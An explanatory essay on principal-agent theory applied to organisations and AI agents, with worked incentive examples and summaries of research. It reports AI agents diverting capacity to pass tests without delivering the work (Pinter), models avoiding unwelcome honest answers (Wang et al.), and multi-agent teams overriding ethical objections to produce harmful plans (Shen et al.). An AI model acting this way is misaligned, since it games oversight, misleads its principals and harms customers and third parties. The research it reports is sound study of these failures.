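# Misaligned Aims Within Organisations and the Design of Safe Recommendations

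## What does it mean for members of one organisation to have different aims?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) does a task on behalf of another (the principal) and the two want different things. Shareholders are principals to a chief executive, who is in turn a principal to the heads of department, and so on down the hierarchy. Since the 1970s economists have worked out what contracts, checks and decision rules can do about the conflict, and where they fall short. More recently researchers have applied the theory to AI systems, which now give advice and do some of the work inside organisations. A language model can be the agent, and it can also be the principal when it divides a job among other models.

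### A launch that suits only one side

Suppose a firm's product head recommends launching a product. The launch earns the firm 40 if the product is sound and costs it 1,000 if the product is faulty. The chance of a fault is 0.1. The head gets a bonus of 10 for launching and loses 5 if a fault appears.

| | Chance | Firm, before paying the bonus | Product head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, product sound | 0.9 | +40 | +10 |
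| Launch, product faulty | 0.1 | −1,000 | +5 |
| Launch, on average | | −64 | +9.5 |
| No launch | | 0 | 0 |

The firm's average payoff from the launch is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −64, and the head's is 10 − 0.1 × 5 = +9.5, so the head gains on average from a launch that the firm should refuse.

The figures in the last two columns are utilities, which are numbers that rank outcomes by how much someone prefers them. Amounts of money can serve as utilities here if both sides care only about the average amount they receive. The figures would be different for a head who worried about their reputation in the trade.

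Two parties are misaligned, in the sense that matters for decisions, when their utilities differ enough that they would choose different actions. With a fault chance of 0.02, the firm would expect +19.2 from a launch and the head +9.9, so they would agree to launch even though their utilities differ. For the firm, a launch has a positive expected utility when 40(1 − p) exceeds 1,000p, where p is the chance of a fault. This holds whenever p is below 1 in 26, or about 3.8 per cent. The head gains 5 even from a product that is certain to fail, so the head recommends a launch at every value of p, and the firm learns nothing about the product from the recommendation.

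That would matter less if the firm could see what the head sees, but usually it can't. Test results, doubts among the engineers, and the head's own aims and abilities are hidden information, meaning facts that the agent knows and the principal does not. How carefully the head ran the tests is hidden action, meaning conduct that the principal cannot observe, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, separate the two by timing: the agent has hidden information before it takes on the task and takes hidden actions afterwards. This distinction is less clear in a case like the launch, where the head learns about faults on the job, so it is simpler to count anything the agent knows and the principal doesn't as hidden information. Partial observability is a looser term for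 any situation in which the principal or an evaluator sees only part of the agent's conduct or results. For example, the board sees the launch date and the first month's sales, but a fault that takes two years to appear is discovered after the head has received the bonus.

A program supervising AI agents may not know everything they know or why they act, even though it could in principle read whatever they write. Rauba and colleagues give three reasons. Each model works from a limited window of text, so what one agent has read stays private unless that agent shares it. The numerical weights that produce a model's behaviour may be open to inspection, but nobody can easily read a plan of action from them. And when an agent explains a decision, it typically composes the explanation afterwards. These reasons are based on how the systems work, not on measurements of how much a supervisor misses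 in practice.

The firm can treat the head's "we should launch" as a recommendation, which is advice to take a particular action that the receiver may follow, check or ignore. Checking the advice before acting on it, for instance with an independent test, is called verification. The value of a test to the firm depends on its price and accuracy. The firm can also use delegation, which means letting the head decide, perhaps only for products under a certain budget.

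The firm can also change the rules. A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns reports and observed actions into decisions, permissions or rewards. The head's present bonus scheme is a bad mechanism. If the firm raised the head's loss after a fault from 5 to 260, the head would break even at a fault chance of 10 in 260, or 1 in 26, the same as the firm, and would then want to launch exactly when the firm does. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when each party does best by reporting truthfully and following the rule. But few employees could pay 26 times their bonus, and paying an agent to take care when nobody can watch raises further difficulties.

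### Agency costs and misdirected rewards

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. They divided the cost of conflicts within this relationship into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, which they defined broadly to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. The agent may spend money on bonding, meaning guarantees that it will not harm the principal or will compensate the principal if it does. The third part is the residual loss, the welfare the principal still forgoes because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones. If the firm follows the product head's advice without checking it, it spends nothing on monitoring, and the whole agency cost is the residual loss of 64, the amount by which launching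 is worse than doing nothing. An expensive inspection regime could eliminate the residual loss and still leave the firm worse off than a cheap one that lets a few bad launches through.

Jensen and Meckling analysed owners and top managers, but they thought the problem was far more general. They saw it at every level of management, in universities, unions and government bureaus, and even where nobody is clearly in charge, as in their own co-authorship. They also warned against speaking of a firm as if it were a person with intentions. They described a firm as a legal fiction that ties together contracts among individuals who want different things. The warning applies to the launch too, where "the firm expects −64" is short for a claim about the people who would bear the loss, presumably the owners. In a real organisation, one has to name those people before a phrase like "the organisation's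 aim" means much.

Jensen and Meckling took people's wants as given. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, examined how principals create problems for themselves by rewarding behaviour they don't want. In one case, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who were underpaid complained, but those who were overpaid mostly kept quiet, so new clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The complaint count was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants, and it mostly missed overpayments.

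Another of Kerr's cases concerns paid advice. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 if they judged an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 if they judged the person competent. Of 598 proceedings that the county began and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr gives no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee, so one can't tell how many of those verdicts resulted from the fee. In general, he chose cases that fit his argument, and he allowed that some employees do good work whatever the reward scheme. But his cases make it hard to put all the blame on the agent. The firm wrote the product head's bonus contract, and it almost exactly matches one of the common follies Kerr lists, in which firms hope for quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects".

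### Different aims, missing information, plain error

A bad launch doesn't prove that anyone's aims differed from the firm's. Suppose the firm replaces the bonus with a fixed share of its profits and losses, so that the head and the firm rank launches alike. If the test reports never arrived, the head might put the chance of a fault at 0.02, expect the firm to gain 19.2, and still recommend the same launch. Even if the head had the reports and the right probability, someone could drop a zero from the cost of a fault. The calculation would then give 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = +26, and the launch would go ahead.

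The three cases look identical to the board, with the same advice and the same expected loss of 64, but they need different remedies. Changing the head's pay will not supply the missing reports. A head on the original bonus would launch at any probability, so more reports will not change that head's advice.

Researchers have disagreed for some time about whether AI systems can be misaligned in the way the product head is, or only misinformed. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the human and artificial cases are fundamentally different. They reasoned that employees have their own desires, whereas a machine has the reward function (a formula that scores outcomes) that its makers give it, so misalignment arises entirely because the principal knows what it wants but has not managed to convey it. In the model they built on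 this view, a human and a robot receive exactly the same payoff but only the human knows the formula behind it, so all the harm comes from missing information. The robot has to learn the formula by watching the human, who does well to teach it.

The argument explicitly assumes that anyone who could write down the right reward function could also program it into the machine. That looks doubtful for current language models. Developers train a model first to predict text and then to produce answers that score well, and the resulting dispositions are not a copy of any formula the developers used. If so, the designer of an AI agent faces hidden aims, much as an employer does, as well as a robot that is still learning.

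Experiments can partly separate the sources of harm. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models four stylised diagnostic problems, including structural heart disease and fever in children. They asked each model for the probability that the patient had the condition and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. From the two answers, they estimated how much weight the model's choices gave to a missed illness and to a deferral, relative to a false alarm. They needed both answers because different combinations of beliefs and payoffs can produce the same choice. For example, a head with the firm's own payoffs would advise launching at a fault chance of 0.02, and a head on the bonus would give the same advice at 0.9.

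Supplying missing information can shift a model's apparent aims as well as its beliefs, at least in the systems that Yamin and colleagues tested. They forecast how much the models would improve when given the correct probability, assuming that this would correct their beliefs and leave their preferences unchanged. The forecast improvement correlated at −0.26 with the observed improvement. When they re-estimated the preferences after supplying the probability, the correlation rose to 0.75, though part of that rise is unsurprising because the new estimates came from the same decisions they were used to explain. Once given the probability, the models chose as if deferring had become less attractive.

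### In what sense an AI agent has a utility

All of this assumes that we can write a column of utilities for an AI agent as we did for the product head. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, distinguish two ways to understand such a column. On the literal reading, an AI system's preferences are the rewards used in its training. Those rewards are complicated and opaque, and nobody can simply look up what preferences they have left behind. On the other reading, a utility is a compact description of consistent choices. Saying that a system prefers x to y then means that it chooses x when it could have had y, and implies nothing about feelings or experience.

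The second reading rests on old mathematics, which *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out. Preferences must be complete, so that for any two outcomes the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, so that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. One can then assign each outcome a number U such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. For choices under risk, the utility of a gamble must also equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the size of the numbers matters as well as their order. The firm's ranking of +40 above 0 and 0 above −1,000 is therefore not enough to determine whether it should launch when the chance of a fault is 0.1. The order is enough for the head, who does better by launching whether or not a fault appears.

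Principal-agent theory can work with the second reading because its theorems depend only on what an agent would choose under each possible rule. Two agents that would make the same choices under every rule are equivalent in the theory, whatever happens inside them. Bergemann and colleagues compare the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise revenue without knowing how a bidder's brain arrives at a bid.

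It remains an empirical matter whether AI systems choose consistently enough. Mazeika and colleagues put pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes ("You receive a pet parrot" is one) to 23 language models. In the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Those were stated preferences, with nothing riding on the answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start on the tasks they chose. Cycles again became rarer as general capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 on a set of everyday questions. On a set of occupational tasks the trend faded to −0.25, indistinguishable from zero, once they left out models that picked largely by an option's position on the page. (They reply, fairly, that choosing by position is itself a kind of incoherence.)

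Some of the dispositions Wang and colleagues found are directly relevant to advice. All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, such as "your product is faulty". They doubt that anyone deliberately trained the models to do this, but they couldn't trace where the tendency came from because they didn't have access to the models before final training.

The second reading fails when choices in one setting do not carry over to another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked high and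 another for an outcome it ranked low. Language-model judges, who did not know which version was which, preferred the high-utility version 51.2 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. Pieces written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons, so the judges could detect better work. A sponsor's promise in a prompt is a weak reward, and the interval leaves room for a small effect. Even so, a principal who based a bonus scheme on the fitted utilities would have gained almost nothing from it.

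Models' stated preferences about money are no better at predicting their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' final-round choices, where there is no later move to plan for, with predictions from preferences fitted to their answers to questionnaire-style questions. The predictions were wrong, most consistently about how much the model would earn for itself.

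Asking the agent what it wants works even less well. In the diagnostic experiments of Yamin and colleagues, the fitted preferences matched between 61 and 82 per cent of a model's ordinary decisions, depending on the model, while the models' self-reported preferences matched between 24 and 60 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues accept that an AI agent's preferences usually have to be read as conditional on its instructions, and the evidence suggests that they should be read as conditional on the kind of decision as well. A firm that uses a language model as its product head would do best to estimate the model's utility from launch recommendations made under the instructions it will have in that role, and to re-estimate it whenever those instructions change.

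## How do individually sensible choices lead an organisation to cause harm?

Anyone who read the product head's bonus contract could have predicted the bad launch, but harm is often harder to trace to a single clause. Even when a firm pays for something it actually wants, shares its profits equally and employs nobody who means harm, its members' choices can add up to a loss for the firm or for people outside it.

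### Paying for what the firm can count

Suppose an engineer divides the day between building features, which the firm can count, and looking for faults, which it can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed incentive pay for this kind of work in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A bonus makes people work harder, and when they have several tasks, it also shifts their attention towards the tasks that earn it. The paper's leading example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test.

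In the model, the agent chooses an effort t₁ on the measured task and t₂ on the unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The agent likes work up to a point, and so does some even on a fixed wage. The principal adds a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance, which is t₁ plus random noise. The agent then raises t₁ until its marginal cost reaches α, but raises t₂ only until its marginal cost reaches zero, because t₂ earns no bonus.

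For the engineer, let C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are hours of effort. The term ½t₁t₂ means that time spent on one task makes an hour on the other more tiring. Solving the two conditions gives t₁ = 4 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2α/3. Suppose also that an hour on features is worth 3 to the firm and an hour on faults is worth 8.

| | No bonus | Bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on features | 4 | 8 |
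| Hours on faults | 4 | 2 |
| Value of the work to the firm | 44 | 40 |
| Engineer's personal cost (negative = enjoyment) | −24 | −18 |
| Value minus cost | 68 | 58 |

The engineer now works ten hours instead of eight and doubles the output of features, but the two sides together are worse off by 10. The loss arises because the other task carries no bonus. The bonus of 3 for features is exactly what an hour on them is worth to the firm, so it looks right when considered alone.

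Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the general case:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, the C terms are second derivatives of the cost, r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces, which is a half for the engineer. The numerator is 3 − 8 × ½ = −1, so the firm would do best to charge the engineer slightly for building features. If engineers can hold back finished features without losing anything by it, such a charge is useless and the best bonus is zero. Noise and risk aversion appear only in the denominator, where they shrink the bonus but can't change its sign, so the firm would have no reason to pay a bonus for features however accurately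 it counted them.

They also prove a starker result about a building contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail can't be measured, though the job is worth nothing without them. If effort on these and effort on speed are interchangeable for the contractor, the best linear contract is a flat fee, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed. Under a flat fee, the contractor is willing to work for a certain time and doesn't care how to divide it, so the homeowner can ask for the best division. The result depends on that willingness, because a flat fee would get no work from a contractor who does nothing without a bonus.

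Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence on how firms arrange jobs, which fits the theory but does not test it very hard. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives where they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentives. The theory also suggests putting measurable and unmeasurable tasks in different people's jobs, so that a bonus for features no longer draws effort away from the search for faults.

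Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), applied this thinking to the sales scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo. He called the bank's monetary incentives powerful but misaligned, and said they led some managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses. A phony account is worse than a neglected duty because the seller fakes the measure itself. The 1991 model can accommodate this. If manipulation wastes resources, the principal should weaken the bonus until the waste it still causes balances the real work it still produces. But pay can't be the whole explanation, since by Holmström's account only some of the managers did it. He concluded more broadly that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives for their own staff and sometimes shouldn't pay for performance at all.

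### When everyone shares the result

Suppose next that four engineers are jointly responsible for a product's safety, and the firm sees only the overall result. Each unit of effort adds 12 to the product's value, which the engineers split equally, and supplying a units costs an engineer a². The four would do best if each supplied 6 units, which would leave each with 72 − 36 = 36. But an engineer receives only 3 of the 12 that an extra unit creates, so each stops at 1.5 units and ends up with 18 − 2.25 = 15.75. All four would prefer the first outcome, but none of them can bring it about alone.

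In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström proved that no way of dividing the output, equal or unequal, solves the problem. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), fill the gaps in the proof. The result applies to teams of at least two agents who care only about money and their own effort. Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, with returns that never increase, and the cost of effort rises smoothly, with marginal costs that never fall. Pay can depend only on total output, all of which must be divided among the agents, however much they produce. Under these conditions, if the efficient plan needs some effort from every agent, no sharing rule makes that plan an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only their own.

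The proof relies on the fact that no one can tell which of the four engineers caused a fall in output. At the efficient plan, an engineer who lets output fall by 1 saves effort worth about 1, so the rule must cut that engineer's pay by at least that much to deter it. Since the rule can't single out that engineer, it must cut all four engineers' pay by this amount, which comes to at least about 4 in total. But a rule that always hands out the whole output can cut total pay only by the 1 that was lost.

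The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that the team keeps all of its output. If someone outside the team can keep whatever isn't paid out, the problem has an easy solution in theory. Efficient output in the example is 288, so a principal could pay each engineer 40 if output reaches 288 and nothing otherwise. No engineer gains by slacking alone, because an effort costing 36 earns 40. The principal keeps the remaining 128. An owner can therefore serve a purpose besides supervision, by keeping the output when the team misses the target. The arrangement is fragile, because it is also an equilibrium for everyone to do nothing. If the other three engineers do nothing, the fourth would need 24 units of effort, at a cost of 576, to earn 40. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that contracts of this kind don't generally produce efficient effort when the members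 dislike risk.

Better measurement can restore efficient effort here, which a more accurate count of features could not do for the lone engineer. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a condition for output with m separate dimensions. In all but exceptional cases, a rule that hands out the whole output, never fines anyone beyond their means and still produces efficient effort exists exactly when the members' total number of effort choices, divided by n − 1 for a team of n, is less than m. Four engineers with one choice each give 4/3, so two dimensions of output are enough and one is not. Presumably this is because different people's slacking leaves different traces. (Whether teams of AI agents lose effort in the same way is a question for experiments.)

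### Losses that fall on someone else

A sharing rule can also leave the person who decides with too little of a loss. Suppose the firm replaces the product head's bonus with 5 per cent of whatever the launch earns or loses. The head would then receive 2 from a sound product and owe 50 for a faulty one. Nobody on an ordinary salary can be made to pay that, so in practice the head would only lose the job, which is worth, say, 20. The head gains from a launch when 2(1 − p) exceeds 20p, which means that p, the chance of a fault, is below 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent. The firm wants to launch only when that chance is below 3.8 per cent. Between those figures the head launches and the owners lose on average, even though the contract appears to share losses as well as gains.

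The owners may be in the same position towards everyone else. Suppose a faulty product also costs customers 500 that they never recover. If their losses are counted, the launch is worthwhile only when 40(1 − p) exceeds 1,500p, or when p is below 2.6 per cent. With a fault chance of 3 per cent, the firm expects to gain 8.8 and its customers expect to lose 15. A product head whose aims matched the firm's would launch. Preventing this harm takes liability, regulation or a conscience. Better internal incentives can't prevent it, because the owners themselves want the launch.

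### Bad news on its way up

The board might still stop a bad launch if it heard about the faults. Holmström described his first job, as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. Headquarters had built a planning model with thousands of variables to advise top management on investment, and sent him, aged 23, to collect the data. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. Data came slowly, and after some months he concluded that the project was misguided.

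He didn't blame gaming for all of the problems. Good data would have been scarce even if everyone had meant well, and linked factories often disagreed about the figures. He had more success with small models that helped each factory plan its own production. With these, he went back to explain why the model gave its answer and to learn what it had left out. He also tried to repair the incentives by proposing that factories pay for their capital at a price set partly by a kind of internal market. That attempt failed, and he now regards such schemes as generally misguided. This is one man's recollection, and it concerns bids for money more than warnings of danger, but a manager whose project would lose its funding over a bad test result has the same motive.

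A little filtering at each level can do a lot of damage. Suppose that tests always reveal a fault, that three managers stand between the engineers and the board, and that each passes on bad news 80 per cent of the time and never invents any. A warning then reaches the board with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. If one product in ten is faulty, the chance of a fault when the board has heard nothing is 0.0488/0.9488, or 5.1 per cent, which is above the firm's limit of 3.8 per cent. A board that treats silence as a clean report will launch, and will lose 13.5 on average each time. Silence would justify a launch only if each manager passed on bad news more than 86 per cent of the time. Each manager may feel they have been fairly candid, and none of them alone caused the launch.

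### An incomplete aim pursued to the limit

The engineer on a bonus still gave faults some attention, because feature work was tiring and after eight hours doing more of it wasn't worth the effort. A program that maximises a score may not have such a stopping point. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out what happens without one.

The principal, a human, cares about L attributes of the world. The agent, a robot, receives a proxy objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. The human's utility U is also continuous and increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot moves the world through feasible states to maximise the proxy.

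If the world reaches a stable state as the robot optimises the proxy, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one a little further, spend the freed resources on something in the proxy, and score higher. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum might be quite acceptable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact, which for these sets means closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough move in any direction leads somewhere impossible or somewhere bad. They prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for unlimited loss, meaning that for any continuous, increasing proxy that omits something, any omitted attribute and any utility level u, however low, there is a floor for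 that attribute low enough that fully optimising the proxy leaves the human at u or below.

To illustrate the condition, suppose there are two attributes, profit x and safety y, with x + y ≤ 10, and the proxy is profit alone.

| Profit | Safety | Utility if U = x + y | Utility if U = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 15 | −5 | 10 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | 10 | −1,024 |

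With the first utility, a unit of profit always makes up for a unit of safety, so the robot does no harm however far it goes. The set of acceptable states is unbounded, and so not compact. With the second, each lost unit of safety hurts twice as much as the one before, while extra profit is worth less and less. The trade therefore turns harmful because of the compactness assumption. This assumption is fairly mild, because people do seem to value most things less the more they have of them. For the loss to grow without bound, the low floor is needed as well. If safety can't fall below zero, the loss stops at −1.

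The paper's own example is a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility, U, is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the system optimised only the first two, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6 and no attribute can go below zero. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy, which is the sum of the first two, has risen from 6 to 14.1, while utility has fallen from 18 to 14.1. The loss is real but limited. Whether a real system resembles the recommender or the last row of the table depends on how bad the neglected attributes can get.

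Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that three remedies work under the further assumptions that U is concave, C is convex, and both are smooth. The first is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility. This is difficult because the human must protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The second remedy is for the human to review the state at regular intervals and then replace the proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot might destroy a great deal of one thing to gain a little of another, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing. But if the robot never wastes resources, the human can set the proxy to the J attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and the first small steps are then certain to help. The human updates this list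 at each review. This works only while the robot makes small changes between reviews. A firm that resets its targets every quarter relies on the same condition, usually without checking it.

Combining the two methods works better than using either alone, though it has the practical difficulties of both. If the robot trades the least valuable attribute for the most valuable one at each review and holds everything else constant, the process converges on the best feasible state.

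### Does competition remove the harm?

A firm whose agents pursue the wrong score produces less. In the model economy in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), the market penalises such a firm up to a point.

Each firm has a fixed amount A of AI capacity and hands control of it to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task that earns it a proxy score, such as passing a software evaluation without delivering the software. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

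m(X) Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀),

where Π is the firm's profit, ψ is the weight on the proxy score, b₀ sets how quickly extra diversion loses its appeal, and X is total diversion across all firms. Diversion also endangers everyone. With probability q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is, a common loss strikes and leaves only a fraction ρ of output. The factor m = 1 − q + ρq is the share of profit that owners can expect to keep.

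Changes in wages limit diversion because the agent cares about profit. If all the agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with and want fewer workers. With a fixed supply of labour, wages fall until everyone is employed again. Cheaper labour makes each unit of useful AI more profitable, so an agent gives up more profit by diverting another. If ψ is small enough, the agents may divert nothing, and then a misaligned objective does no harm. An agent that did not care about profit would ignore wages and divert everything.

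The common loss works against this. More diversion makes the loss more likely, which lowers the profit an agent can expect from honest work. The proxy score stays the same, because a test passed today still counts after a disaster. Honest work therefore becomes relatively less attractive, and agents divert still more. Pinter shows that an economy with fixed risk has only one equilibrium, while one in which risk depends on diversion can have several. The worked example has three, with about 3, 35 and 87 per cent of capacity diverted. The chances of a common loss, calculated from the formula for q, are roughly 14, 83 and 99 per cent. Only expectations differ between the three cases, since the firms, agents and technology are identical. The example's parameters are extreme, as the loss destroys 99 per cent of output. The feedback also requires the proxy score to be safer than profit. If a common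 loss reduced both in the same proportion, the feedback would disappear, but the danger to everyone else would remain.

So a firm bears the loss when its agent produces less, but not the danger its agent creates for others. This is the same problem as that of the launch and its customers, but across a whole economy. It also affects investment. An owner deciding how much AI capacity to install takes wages and the common risk as given, but when all owners expand together, wages rise, diversion becomes more attractive and the risk grows. In one numerical example, each firm installs 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best for human welfare.

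With two industries, the result can reverse. Pinter gives an example in which agents in one industry divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and those in the other divert 0.25 per cent. Expanding the second industry makes the first one's goods scarcer and more expensive, which draws some of the diverted capacity back into production, and total diversion falls slightly. A small charge on AI capacity therefore raises welfare in the first industry but lowers it in the second. If every firm checks its agents' work more, useful output and wages rise, which offsets part of the benefit. Shifting a little money from new capacity to verification still raises welfare in the one-industry model, provided that firms start from their own best choices and the feedback from risk isn't too strong.

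Nobody has measured the quantities in this model, so Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, three times each, to get a sense of scale. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium with 1 to 6.6 per cent of capacity diverted and a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of common loss. But Pinter points out that the low diversion mostly comes from the values the language models supplied, and two of their more pessimistic scenarios imply a 68 and an 83 per cent chance of common loss.

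The model also leaves out what many people would mean by market discipline, because its firms can't switch AI providers. Pinter suggests adding that choice in future work. Switching might help a good deal, but a firm would first have to notice the diversion, and an agent that diverts capacity to passing tests will have good test results.

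## Do teams of AI agents behave worse than one agent working alone?

Unlike employees, copies of one language model that are all told to work towards the same goal have no bonuses to earn or budgets to protect. If each copy behaves well alone, one might therefore expect the team to behave at least as well. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on twelve tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They use "AI organisation" to mean a group of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work towards one goal.

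### Ten proposals and two programs

In ten of the tasks, the model acts as a consultancy answering a client's request for a proposal. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on large enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each client wants something that has got a real company into legal trouble. One client, a bank, wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent in 18 months and mentions that its most profitable customers are often low-income households and members of minority communities, who refinance or pay late fees. This task is based on Countrywide Financial's $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending. In the team version, managers, specialists and interns email each other in rounds, and a communications director writes the proposal. In the solo version, a single agent gets the list of roles and acts out the discussion itself before writing the proposal.

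Language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on two scales. For business value, they judged it as a sceptical client would, on criteria such as originality, practicality, savings and speed. For ethics, they used eight headings, including discrimination, cruelty and privacy, adapted from the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Shen and colleagues claim only that the ethics scale measures how well proposals follow the developer's specification. The two scales are not fully independent, because a proposal scores lower on business value if it swaps the client's problem for a more ethical one.

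In the other two tasks, the agents write software, which Shen and colleagues scored by running it on data the agents hadn't seen. One program recommends 50 news articles. Its business score rises with total views, and its ethics score falls with the share of misinformation. In this data, misinformation tends to attract more views. The other program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and has to balance the cost of treatment against missed cases. In the team version, a project manager divides the job among coders, who approve each other's work.

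### The gap with Claude Opus 4.1

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents behaved less ethically than one agent working alone, though they produced more business value. On the consultancy tasks, teams scored about 3.3 points higher than the lone agent for business value and 2.92 points lower for ethics. On the software tasks, where scores run from 0 to 1, their ethics scores were 0.142 lower for news and 0.154 lower for sepsis.

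The consultancy gap is partly due to lone agents refusing more often, since a refusal scores close to the maximum for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. That figure could be misleading if lone agents refused the worst requests and answered only the mild ones, but the gap also appears within single scenarios. On a request to boost painkiller sales, for instance, lone agents averaged 5.16 and teams 3.42.

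Language models used as graders might simply give higher scores to cautious wording. Shen and colleagues therefore had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from a team, and told them to judge what would happen if a company followed the plan, regardless of its tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams 0.38 and the lone agents 0.72. The language models' scores for the same proposals were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction. The human raters were crowdworkers, and only one rated each proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

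### How a team loses a constraint

One of the two main patterns Shen and colleagues found in the transcripts is that when a team splits up a job, the overall constraint may not reach every part of it. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation saying that the system should minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be misinformation. The team's final list was 88 per cent misinformation. The lone agent in the corresponding run included a penalty for misinformation in its formula, and its list was 20 per cent misinformation. The team's code reads like part of a tool for flagging suspect articles for review, so this may have been a plain error that nobody was in a position to notice. The team's list did bring in more views, 4.1 million against 2.7 million.

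The second pattern is that objections fail to stop harmful plans. Agents working on narrow subtasks often ignored emails from other agents that raised ethical concerns. If an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and carried on. Agents that objected also gave way, adding caveats to a harmful plan that a lone agent would have replaced. For the bank, one team proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, and responded to ethical concerns by planning to document business reasons for "regulatory defense". A lone agent refused to target vulnerable people and proposed fairer loans and financial education. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that a group's mistaken consensus can also override an agent's correct knowledge of the facts.

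These examples show how a team can go wrong, but not how much of the gap each pattern explains.

### Rearranging the team

To test whether poor organisational design had caused the trouble, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, varying the hierarchy, the mix of roles and who could email whom. These differences had little effect, though hierarchies and hub-and-spoke teams scored slightly lower on both business and ethics.

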